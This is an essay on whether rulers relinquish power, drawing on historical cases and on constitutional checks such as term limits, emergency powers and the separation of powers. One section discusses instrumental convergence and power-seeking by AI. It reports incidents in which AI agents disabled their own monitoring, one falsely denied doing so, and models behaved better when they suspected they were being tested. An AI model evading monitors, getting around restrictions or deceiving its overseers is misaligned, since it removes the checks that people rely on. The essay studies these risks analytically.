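George Washington, who lived after Trenchard, is the strongest counterexample. He gave up command of a victorious army in 1783. In 1796 he declined to run for a third term as president, although the Constitution then set no limit on terms and he would very probably have won. Newspapers had been attacking him for years and he was tired of it, so a defender of Trenchard's rule could reply that he was not having his own way. But every ruler meets some opposition. If that is enough to explain away a resignation, no resignation could count against the rule, and we would learn nothing about rulers from it. Trenchard's claim about motives has the same weakness, since he could always suppose that a ruler's public spirit concealed some private grievance.

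We can test the rule if we decide in advance what would count as an exception. A fair standard would be a ruler who knew they could stay in power without serious danger but left anyway. Washington meets that standard, so the universal rule is false. Diocletian may meet it too. These cases don't refute the weaker rule that most rulers who can safely stay do so. To test that properly, researchers would have to count all the rulers who had the choice, including the many who stayed and aren't remembered for it.

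Washington could also give up power safely. He had a large estate to return to, nobody wanted to jail him, and he expected the constitution to protect him as well as his successor's opponents. His conduct fits Hobbes's picture of a person who feels secure and turns to other pleasures. It counts mainly against the view that the appetite for power has no limit.

### Would a machine seek power?

Hobbes's argument depends on the ruler's situation rather than on appetite. Anyone who wants something in the future, and might be prevented from getting it, has a reason to acquire the means of securing it. Gordon's first premise might therefore apply to machines, even though they have no hormones and no ancestors who competed for rank.

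AI researchers have a similar argument. Steve Omohundro made a version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For almost any goal, an agent is less likely to achieve it if someone switches the agent off or changes its goal, and more likely to achieve it with more money, computing power or influence. An agent that understands this and plans ahead has a reason to avoid interference and gather resources, even if it does not value survival or power for their own sake. The argument is stronger when the agent has rivals, as Hobbes's kings do, but it also holds without them.

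*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of this argument. In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose among three others. If we pick the agent's ranking of the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first only one time in four, and the agent does best to keep running the other three times. If it could choose among 99 outcomes by running, shutdown would be best only one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar tendency holds in a broad class of environments, for agents that choose perfectly.

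The counting argument works only if goals are random, but developers train models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. An agent that wants to stop when its user says so achieves its goal by shutting down. The proof also assumes agents that always make the best choice for their goals, and today's systems are much less consistent than that. Real systems may still be unsafe, because training can fail to produce the intended goals, but we cannot use the theorem alone to estimate how likely a given system is to seek power.

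J. Dmitri Gallow raised a further difficulty in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. Such an agent tends to preserve its desires, keep later choices open and leave less to chance. Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources or self-improve, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

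Seeking power is not always worthwhile for an agent, because gathering resources takes time and people may take the agent off its task if they catch it. An assistant with an hour to book a flight gains almost nothing from more computing power, while an agent that runs a company for five years might gain a lot. We should therefore expect the incentive to seek power to be weak in short, closely supervised tasks, and stronger as people give agents longer tasks, broader goals and less supervision.

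The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence, though mostly about a more modest kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Usually the model had got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

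Two of OpenAI's cases come closer to what Gordon feared. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

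On these accounts, the agents pushed against their limits, but most of the behaviour looks like excessive determination to finish a task rather than a plan to accumulate power. This supports Gordon's third premise, that agents push against limits, more than his first. Even so, an agent that removes its monitoring to finish a job has removed a check, and the people relying on that check are no safer than if the agent had done it to gain power.

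It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. In a July test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of them may have behaved better because they thought someone was watching, as Nero did in his early years.

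Developers can change a model's dispositions directly, which no one can do with a human ruler. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly". If the methods improve, a model may be less inclined to seek power than a human ruler is. However, the people who control the training would then decide the model's dispositions, and they are subject to appetite, corruption, fear and selection like everyone else.

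## How temporary powers become permanent

An emergency is a good time to ask for more power, because people who might otherwise refuse want quick action and expect the arrangement to end. In his letter of 1723, Trenchard claimed that such arrangements usually do not end, and that rulers turn an extraordinary power granted for one occasion into an ordinary one that they use "when there is no occasion". He wrote that temporary commissions had sometimes become perpetual this way, and that "three years have been improved into seven".

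A temporary grant of power gives its holder soldiers, money or jobs to hand out, and the holder uses them to remove the time limit. This is how Gordon's second and third premises apply to public office.

### Three years into seven

Under the Triennial Act of 1694, no parliament could last longer than three years. Eagles (2024) explains in *The rules governing lengths of parliaments in the 18th century* that frequent elections had been a central demand of the Whig party. By 1716 the Whigs were in government under a new king, George I, and did not want to fight the election due in 1718. They passed the Septennial Act, which allowed parliaments to last seven years and applied to the one then sitting. Members elected for three years had therefore given themselves up to seven, and the next election came in 1722.

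The preamble to the Septennial Act, reprinted in the statute collection *George I*, gives two kinds of justification. The first is that elections were expensive and stirred up "heats and animosities", which would be true in any year. The second is the danger "at this juncture" that supporters of the exiled Stuart dynasty, who had rebelled in 1715, might do so again with foreign help. That danger could have justified postponing one election. Parliament instead set a seven-year maximum for every future parliament. That limit lasted until 1911, long after the Stuart threat had ended. Hanham, in *Septennial Act*, calls the rebellion a pretext and says the longer gaps between elections helped keep the Whigs in government for three decades.

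The Whigs did all this openly and lawfully. The Lords approved the bill by 69 votes to 36, and about 25 Whigs in the Commons voted against it. Politics also became calmer, as the Act's supporters had promised. Any later parliament could have gone back to three years, but its members would have had to shorten their own terms. Parliament eventually reduced the maximum, but only to five years.

The Act fits Trenchard's description, except that Parliament never presented the seven-year term as temporary, even though the danger was. A power with an expiry date is a harder test of his claim, and the best-known example is Roman.

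### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally gave its highest office to two consuls, who could block each other. When this arrangement was too slow, or when both consuls were away, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator outranked all other magistrates. He was supposed to resign when he finished the task, and he could not stay longer than six months even if it was unfinished. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) cites the dictatorship as a famous case of an emergency power that expires automatically, so nobody has to act to end it.

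The dictator faced other restraints. By custom the consul named somebody else as dictator, so the man who declared the emergency did not receive the power. The Senate kept control of public money. Trenchard noted that the people sometimes overruled a dictator. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, won, and resigned after about two weeks.

The Romans appointed dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and then none for 120 years. Trenchard argued that once Rome had distant territories and great armies, the Romans thought the office too dangerous to trust to anyone. A more mundane explanation is that a dictator's six-month term was too short for a war overseas, and the Senate could instead extend a consul's military command after his year in office ended.

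Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, after winning a civil war and occupying Rome. An assembly passed a law making him dictator, with no time limit, to rewrite the constitution. He later resigned, but he had shown that the old title could be used for a new kind of rule. Julius Caesar then held the office for increasingly long terms. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days, long enough to hold elections. He took the office again the next year for a longer period, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC in perpetuity. He was assassinated within weeks, and the Romans abolished the office by law.

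This history counts against Trenchard's claim that rulers always turn extraordinary powers into ordinary ones. If he were right, some dictator should have done so in the first three centuries, but nobody seems to have remembered one who refused to leave, though the stories about the earliest dictators come from writers who lived much later. Sulla and Caesar each already held power because they commanded armies that had beaten the Republic's other armies, and the dictatorship gave that power legal form.

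Military commands are a better example of what Trenchard had in mind. The Senate first extended one in 327 BC, for a consul in the middle of a siege, and over time extensions became routine. Caesar received command of Gaul for five years and then for five more, long enough for his soldiers to become loyal to him personally. The dictatorship alarmed people more, but it lapsed on schedule for centuries, while extended commands grew until they could destroy the Republic. The dictatorship's six-month limit had worked when soldiers were farmers who went home after the campaign, but it could not restrain a general whose men depended on him for their pay and land.

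### Higgs's ratchet

Few modern emergencies end in dictatorship. In the 1980s the economist Robert Higgs described a less dramatic pattern in the United States, in which government grows suddenly in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. He compared this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction.

A crisis permanently enlarges government only if government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government of size 100 is growing at 2 per cent a year when a war begins. It reaches 200 during the war and has fallen to 130 five years after the war began. Without the war it would have been about 110, so the ratchet accounts for about 20 of the 30 points of growth. But if government later grew more slowly until it was back on its old path, the war would have had no permanent effect.

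Higgs explained the growth phase partly by public demand. In a crisis, people want the government to act immediately and tolerate less debate about what it does. Governments also find ways to hide the cost. For example, conscripting soldiers at low wages, instead of paying enough to attract volunteers, shifts much of the cost from taxpayers to the conscripts, and that part never appears in the budget.

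Several things then prevent a full retreat. The staff of emergency agencies know their programmes better than anyone else and can argue for keeping them. The firms and citizens who benefit will also defend them. Court rulings that approved emergency measures remain as precedents. Higgs put most weight on changed expectations. People who had feared that economic controls would lead to censorship or cancelled elections find that neither happened, so they object less the next time. All of this can happen without a ruler who craves power, as long as officials sincerely believe in their work.

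Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* describes the state of emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 because of the fighting in Korea. The emergency remained in force until 1976, and the government used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam. Emergency laws that stay available in this way could also matter if a president combined them with AI.

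Economists who looked for the ratchet in spending figures found only limited evidence of it. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, Holcombe could clearly identify only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression. Tullock, in *Government Spending*, objected that the ratchet theory does not explain the long period of level spending from 1790 to 1929, which includes the Civil War.

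Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, studied Sweden and Britain from the early nineteenth century onwards. They found some evidence of a ratchet in Britain after 1948, but it came from rapid growth in good times, not from spending that rose in recessions and stayed up. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending. Spending can also fall, as it did in Sweden, from 60 per cent of national income in 1980 to 54.3 per cent in 2006.

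Higgs replied, in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that the critics had mistaken his theory for one about spending alone, and that some of them expected a law of history without exceptions. He has a point about spending, since a government that gains the authority to ration steel or open private letters may spend very little on it. But authority is much harder to measure than spending, and because nobody has measured it, his theory is also hard to refute. Time limits on office are easier to study because researchers can check whether a president left on the due date.

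### Presidents at the end of their terms

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They counted 60 attempts to evade the limit, of which 40 succeeded. Some presidents lost office before the limit would have applied. Of those who reached it, about a third tried to evade it and roughly a fifth succeeded. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half tried.

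No president in the study ignored the constitution outright. Two-thirds of the attempts to get around term limits relied mainly on amending the constitution, and about 60 per cent of those worked. Five presidents had a new constitution written and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, and all five succeeded. Six relied mainly on courts or legal arguments to establish that the limit did not apply to them, and only one failed. Another six tried to install a successor they could control. Four of these attempts failed, as Gordon might have predicted, since the successor holds the office and has his own reasons to keep it.

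The study is unusual in covering failed attempts. In most of them, the president gave up or lost because of widespread popular resistance. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. Colombia's Constitutional Court, which stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, was the only court that halted an attempt. Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

One possible reason is that an amendment takes time and happens in public, so opponents can organise against it, while a court ruling has already been made when they hear about it. But the success rates aren't a reliable ranking of the methods, because a president who asks the courts for another term has probably secured the judges' support first, and might have succeeded by amendment too.

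The design of a term limit may also matter. Trenchard admired a Roman law that made a man wait ten years before holding the same office again. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) supports a similar approach, arguing that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a temporary ban than a permanent one because they can hope to return. While they are away, rivals have a chance to grow stronger. But a leader can sometimes keep control while out of office. Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin only from a third consecutive term, so he let Dmitry Medvedev serve as president, kept control himself, and came back.

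### Counting the powers that lapsed

Trenchard's "infinite examples" may be a biased sample, because historians write more about powers that grew than about those that lapsed. Caesar is the subject of many books, but hardly anyone can name the dictator of 202 BC, who held elections and then left office. A reader who learns about emergency powers from history books will therefore overestimate how often rulers keep them.

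Finding out how often temporary powers outlast their limits requires looking at every grant of power, not just the abused ones. Versteeg and colleagues did this for term limits by examining every one that was about to apply. Bjørnskov and Voigt did it for states of emergency, which suspend some rights and shift power to the executive. About nine constitutions in ten provide for them, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), their chapter in the same book, examines 853 declarations and classifies 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. At most 13 per cent unlawfully continued beyond the legal limit, because the figure also includes emergencies that governments declared improperly or in which they broke the rules.

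In another chapter, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how long countries took to regain their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies. They found that "a fair share" recovered very rapidly. Others took a very long time, and some may never have recovered in practice.

So the objection defeats Trenchard's claim that *every* extraordinary power becomes ordinary, but it does not show that encroachment is rare, because the counts are biased too. A lawful emergency can last for decades. Egypt's lasted from 1981 to 2012, with parliament repeatedly renewing it, as Good Authority notes. A government can also use a temporary power to make a permanent change before the power expires. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures in Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–19, followed by a constitutional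 change, to end the region's autonomy. The most successful encroachments come to be seen as normal. By Queen Victoria's reign, the seven-year parliament was an accepted part of the British constitution, and nobody listing emergency powers would have thought to include it.

### Which powers outlast their occasion

Democracies seem to be at greater risk during emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Another version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 per cent. These are relative risks, so if a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, an increase of 75 per cent would raise it to 7 per cent, and the democracy would still probably not erode. Emergency powers may not cause all of the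 increase, because a democracy already in trouble is more likely to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever allows for both possibilities, since a fever is a symptom of illness and can also make the patient worse.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political turmoil was more likely than a natural disaster to lead to an unlawful emergency. This makes sense because a flood ends visibly, whereas a government can insist for years that its enemies are plotting, as the Whigs did, to their advantage, with the Jacobites.

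The kind of government also matters, but its effect has varied. Across the 853 declarations, autocracies broke their own emergency rules more often than democracies, but the pattern reversed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Perhaps governments under stricter laws had more rules to break when they were in a hurry.

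Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency took longer to return to normal afterwards. Gordon's second premise predicts this, although countries that write such constitutions may differ in other ways as well.

Finally, how long a temporary power lasts depends partly on who has to act for it to continue. Somebody had to break the law to extend a Roman dictator's authority, whereas the seven-year parliament continued unless its own members voted to shorten it. In 2017 only about 36 per cent of constitutions both set a time limit on emergencies and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from just under 19 per cent in 1979. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed going further by requiring a larger majority for each successive extension, so that an ever smaller minority could end the emergency.

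On this evidence, most temporary powers lapse roughly when they should, but a substantial minority do not. They are most likely to persist when the holder can decide whether the danger has passed, started with a great deal of power, and faces a public unable or unwilling to resist. Presidents near the end of their terms in weaker democracies come closest to following Trenchard's rule, but even among them, about half left without trying to stay.

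## Why written limits need rival powers behind them

Popular resistance stopped most of the presidents who tried and failed to outstay their term limits. Gordon's fourth premise implies that every written limit depends on people who will enforce it. The traditional way to provide enforcers is to divide power among several holders and give each a way to obstruct the others. Madison made the best-known argument for this, but the idea is much older than the United States.

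### Polybius and Montesquieu

Polybius was a Greek statesman whom the Romans took hostage in 167 BC, and he came to know Rome's leading men. In the sixth book of *The Histories*, he tried to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in under 53 years, and he gave most of the credit to its constitution. Polybius thought that every simple form of government decays from within, as iron rusts. Kingship turns into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. He believed Rome had lasted because it combined all three forms. The consuls commanded like kings, the Senate controlled the money, and the people elected officials, approved laws and decided on war.

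In the Roman Republic, the consuls, the Senate and the people could each do little without the others. A consul on campaign looked all-powerful, but his soldiers had no grain, clothing or pay unless the Senate provided them, and when he left office he had to account to the people for what he had done. Ordinary citizens were wary of opposing the Senate, because senators judged most of the large lawsuits and could release a public contractor from a bad contract.

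The common people of Rome elected the tribunes, who were the only magistrates who did not have to obey the consuls. A single tribune could stop the Senate from reaching a decision or even meeting. According to Roman tradition, the common people had sworn to kill anyone who harmed a tribune, so a tribune who defied a consul was relying on their threat of violence as well as on a rule.

Polybius sometimes simplified the facts to fit his scheme, according to Walbank, a leading modern scholar of his work. Polybius expected Rome to decline eventually, and events soon after he wrote suggest that the balance was fragile. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to redistribute public land, and another tribune vetoed the bill. Gracchus persuaded the assembly to vote that tribune out of office, and later that year a crowd led by senators beat Gracchus to death.

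The French writer Montesquieu took up the idea in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that anyone with power is apt to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". Polybius had divided power among social groups, and Montesquieu, who took England as his model, also divided it by function, into making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. Rulers who both make the laws and carry them out can write oppressive laws and then apply them oppressively.

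Montesquieu wanted the king to be able to reject laws but not to make them. He thought the Roman tribunes had too much power because they could halt the daily work of government as well as new laws. He preferred to let the legislature examine afterwards how ministers had carried out the law. He also noticed that separate institutions are not always separate powers. Venice had different bodies for legislating, governing and judging, but the same nobility filled all three, so he considered them almost a single power.

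### What Madison meant by tyranny

Critics of the proposed US Constitution quoted Montesquieu to argue that it mixed the three powers, since the president could veto laws and the Senate would try impeachments. Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788), agreeing that the "accumulation of all powers" in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held them, and even if voters had chosen the rulers. His definition depends on how much power rulers have, not on how they use it. A government that held all three powers would be a tyranny even if it treated everyone gently, much as Pettit's kindly master still dominates his slave.

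But Madison denied that every mixture of powers was dangerous. In Britain, Montesquieu's model, the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and the House of Lords was the highest court. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could only have meant that nobody should hold the *whole* of two powers at once. He then went through the state constitutions and found that none kept the powers entirely apart. Maryland's required them to be "forever separate and distinct", yet its legislature chose the governor. In his next essay, Madison argued that some mixing is necessary, because a branch with no say in what the others do cannot stop them.

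### Parchment barriers in Virginia and Pennsylvania

The phrase "parchment barriers" comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 48*. Most of the states had set the boundaries between the branches in writing and trusted everyone to respect them, but Madison thought the legislatures had overstepped them. He believed the drafters had worried so much about another overbearing king that they forgot to guard against elected assemblies. An assembly's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated measure. It also controls the pay of officials in the other branches.

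His first example was Virginia, where he relied on the account of Thomas Jefferson, a former governor. Virginia's constitution ordered the three branches to stay separate, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their salaries, and some of them for their jobs. They were therefore unlikely to object if the legislature took over their work. Objecting would have been useless anyway, because the legislature could turn its decision into a law that they had to obey. Jefferson reported that the legislature had decided many disputes that belonged in the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. He wrote that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", so the legislature's size did not reassure him.

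Pennsylvania had gone further and set up a council of censors to investigate whether the other branches had kept to the constitution. The council that met in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, as the constitution required. The legislature had also violated the right to trial by jury, taken over executive powers, altered judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts. Members on both sides of the council accepted most of these facts.

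This is good evidence that clear written boundaries can fail, although Madison chose only two of the thirteen states. It is weaker evidence that legislatures are the worst offenders. The council had also found frequent breaches by Pennsylvania's executive. Madison excused many of these as products of the war, but he admitted that the war explained some of the legislature's breaches too. He also limited his warning about legislatures to republics that keep the executive weak. In the modern study of term limits by Versteeg and colleagues, presidents encroached, often with a legislature's help.

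The council of censors had its own weakness. It could condemn a law and recommend its repeal, but it could not repeal anything itself.

### Means and motives

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the people who run each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means include vetoes, and salaries that the other branches cannot cut. Madison expected ambition to supply the motive. A senator who wants to be important has a reason to keep the Senate important, so he will defend its powers even if he cares little about liberty.

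An official who lacks either the means or the motive to resist another branch is not much of a check on it. Virginia's judges may well have resented the legislature, but they depended on it for their pay. A president can protect the courts by vetoing a bill that weakens them, but he will probably sign it if he dislikes the judges too.

Madison did not think an absolute veto would be enough, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it in a crisis. Since the legislature was the strongest branch, Madison wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways. The states and the federal government would also watch each other.

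Scholars disagree about who was supposed to settle disputes over the boundaries between branches. Silver (2024), in *Constitutionalism and Publius' Critique of Popular Government*, reads *The Federalist* as seeking to stop people from judging their own cases. On this reading, *The Federalist* treats separation of powers as insufficient and calls for independent judges to guard the constitution. Bowie and Renan's *The Separation-Of-Powers Counterrevolution* emphasizes politics instead, pointing out that presidents and Congress long settled such disputes through bargaining, legislation and public opinion. Until 1926, the Supreme Court had never struck down a law for breaching an implied limit on Congress's power to organize the executive branch.

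A court has no army or money of its own, so an official who loses a case still has to decide whether to obey. The theory needs to explain why he would obey.

### England after 1688

A self-enforcing limit holds because the powerful expect to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast made the idea famous with *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of English royal debt. It begins with the question of why a king would ever repay a loan. He might repay so that he could borrow again, but a king fighting for survival cares little about loans he may need in ten years. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628. They would have had little hope of winning in court, because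 the Stuart kings dismissed judges who ruled against them.

In the Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to William III and Mary II. North and Weingast gave two reasons why William kept to the new settlement. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also agreed to fund the government properly, which allowed him to fight a major war against France. Lenders seem to have trusted the settlement. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

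Other scholars doubt that the settlement caused the fall in interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and moved with Dutch rates. If so, conditions in international markets may explain much of what North and Weingast attributed to the constitution.

Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but argue that the settlement contained very few new rules. A fourteenth-century statute already required a parliament every year. Parliament had created committees to inspect royal spending decades earlier, and in 1641 it had abolished the Star Chamber, the court kings had used to bypass ordinary judges. Kings also knew already that they could be removed, since Charles I had been deposed and beheaded in 1649. In their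 view, the revolution changed Parliament's ability to enforce existing laws.

This is a serious objection to North and Weingast's history, but it supports the fourth premise. Kings had ignored the statute on annual parliaments for centuries, and Charles I had governed for eleven years without calling one. Since 1689 Parliament has met every year, although the settlement required only that it meet "frequently". The written rules hardly changed, so they cannot explain why kings started to behave differently.

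The settlement restrained the king much better than it restrained Parliament. North and Weingast thought that the courts and the need for royal cooperation would keep Parliament from abusing its position, but neither stopped members of Parliament from extending their own terms in 1716.

In a later paper, Weingast and a co-author cite research showing that the median democracy lasts sixteen years. They argue that a democratic constitution survives only if the people who could disrupt it choose not to. Writers on AI have borrowed this line of thought. For example, Dean Ball draws on Madison, and Andy Hall applies the idea to AI companies in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026).

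### A game with two groups

Removing a ruler usually takes many people, and each of them would prefer someone else to take the risk. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A ruler can rob one of two groups, A or B. A group loses 3 if it is robbed and 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in. Suppose the ruler tries to rob A.

| | B resists | B stays out |
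|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses nothing |
| **A submits** | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses nothing |

If the ruler attacked A only once, B would not help, because B saves 1 by staying out whatever A does. If A expects this, it should submit, because resisting alone would raise its loss from 3 to 4.

But suppose the ruler can try again every year, and each group is equally likely to be the next target. If both groups always submit, each loses 1.5 a year on average. Submission is stable because neither group can do better by resisting alone.

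Joint resistance can be stable too. Suppose each group expects the other to resist any robbery, and both will stop cooperating for good if either fails to resist. A ruler who knows this has no reason to try, so the groups lose nothing. If he tries anyway, the group he has spared can save 1 by staying out, but it will then lose an average of 1.5 in every later year. It does better to resist if it cares enough about the future, which with these numbers means giving each year's losses more than 40 per cent of the weight it gives the previous year's.

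The two outcomes differ only in what the groups expect of each other. A clear public rule can therefore help restrain a ruler, even though it cannot enforce itself. Both groups can see whether a king has collected a tax without Parliament's consent, and each knows that the other can see it too. If the rule were only that he should govern moderately, they might disagree about whether he had broken it, and neither would want to resist alone. North and Weingast thought the Declaration of Rights of 1689 helped in this way by setting out what would justify removing a king.

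The game also shows how a ruler can defeat joint resistance. If he always robs A and never B, B doesn't expect to be robbed and has no selfish reason to help A. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many English towns to shut its Whig opponents out of Parliament. These towns elected 104 members, only one of them a Whig. The Crown's Tory supporters were safe and went along with this. But James II then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties combined to remove him.

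### Vigilance and false alarms

People can't resist an encroachment until someone notices it. Republican writers called this vigilance, meaning continuing suspicion and scrutiny of those in power by citizens, the press and rival officials. A constitution can make vigilance easier, for example by protecting newspapers, but it cannot make people pay attention. Pennsylvania's rule about printing bills in advance was meant to help citizens watch the legislature, but it worked only if enough of them complained when the legislature ignored it.

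Madison called the government's dependence on the people its "primary" control and the divisions within the government "auxiliary precautions". Bowie and Renan quote a 1791 essay in which he went further and called public opinion the "real sovereign" in every free government. But his own evidence shows how public suspicion can be misdirected, since Americans had watched their governors closely while their assemblies took over.

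People also lose when they resist a threat that isn't real. In the game, the two groups together lose 2 by resisting and prevent a loss of 3. If we count only the current robbery, resisting is worthwhile only when the alarm is genuine more than two times in three. Deterring later robberies justifies acting on weaker evidence, but people who resist at every rumour will repeatedly take that loss for nothing.

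England had suffered from a false alarm a few years before the Crown reissued the town charters. In 1678 Titus Oates, a disgraced clergyman, invented a Catholic plot to murder Charles II. In the resulting panic, courts sent more than a dozen innocent men to their deaths, and the Whigs tried to bar the king's Catholic brother, the future James II, from the throne. They failed, and the Crown reissued the charters partly in response. The Whigs were wrong about the plot, but they had good reason to fear how James would use power. Their false alarm gave the Crown an excuse to weaken the people who would have opposed him.

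Paranoia can also make it harder to act on a real warning. Pincus and Robinson describe how bitterly the parties hated each other after 1688. One clergyman complained that whatever one side approved, the other rejected for that reason. When people are this divided, they will dismiss a warning from their opponents as a partisan trick, even if the rule is clear and the ruler has plainly broken it.

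### When one party controls every branch

Madison assumed that politicians would be loyal to their own institution. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that loyalty to party soon took its place. A member of Congress from the president's party usually gains more from the president's success than from the power of Congress. When one party controls both branches, Congress can still resist the president but has much less reason to. When different parties control them, the rivalry returns, and it can be fierce enough to stop government from working.

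Montesquieu had noticed something similar in Venice, and Madison in Pennsylvania. In *The Federalist* 50, Madison complained that Pennsylvania's council of censors had itself split into two fixed parties that voted against each other on nearly every question. He hoped that a country as large as the United States would contain too many interests for one faction to dominate, but politicians learned to combine those interests into national parties.

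Party loyalty has limits. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more Supreme Court justices. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. But the Democrats were then a loose coalition in which conservative southerners could defy the president and keep their seats. A legislator who would lose the party's nomination for doing the same is much less likely to try. Some constitutions reduce this problem by giving powers directly to the opposition. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an official inquiry even if the governing majority objects.

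*The Law of Constitutional Capture* (Claus, 2025) instead identifies having one person as chief executive as democracy's greatest structural weakness. Claus argues that a single leader is uniquely able to change what everyone expects the rules to be, and that legislatures and courts cannot fully counteract this. The argument fits the game well, since a ruler can announce a new understanding of the rules in a speech, while opponents have to find each other before they can respond. Claus's explanation is compatible with the party objection, because a single leader is more dangerous with a disciplined party behind him.

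The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems, counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy at the end of 2024 and 19 moving towards democracy. Expert ratings may exaggerate the trend. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of global democratic decline in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. The V-Dem count also covers every kind of democratic decline, so it doesn't show how often party loyalty was the cause.

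Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem found that 52 per cent of the episodes of democratic decline since 1900 had turned into recoveries, as had 73 per cent of those in the past thirty years. In nine out of ten recoveries, the country ended up at least as democratic as it had been before the decline.

Poland is a recent example. After 2015 its governing party filled the constitutional court with allies, and the party's majority in parliament had no wish to stop it. Voters removed that majority in 2023. The new government then tried to repair the courts, but the president was an ally of the old one, and his powers to veto laws or refer them to the same constitutional court slowed the repair. Those powers had done little to prevent the original damage.

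## The case for concentrated authority

Checks can obstruct good government as well as bad, as Poland's voters found when they tried to repair their courts after 2023. Defenders of strong authority think republicans underestimate this problem. They reject Gordon's fifth premise, that a free people should divide power, limit how long anyone holds it, and watch those who do, though some agree with him about human ambition.

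### Hobbes and Hamilton

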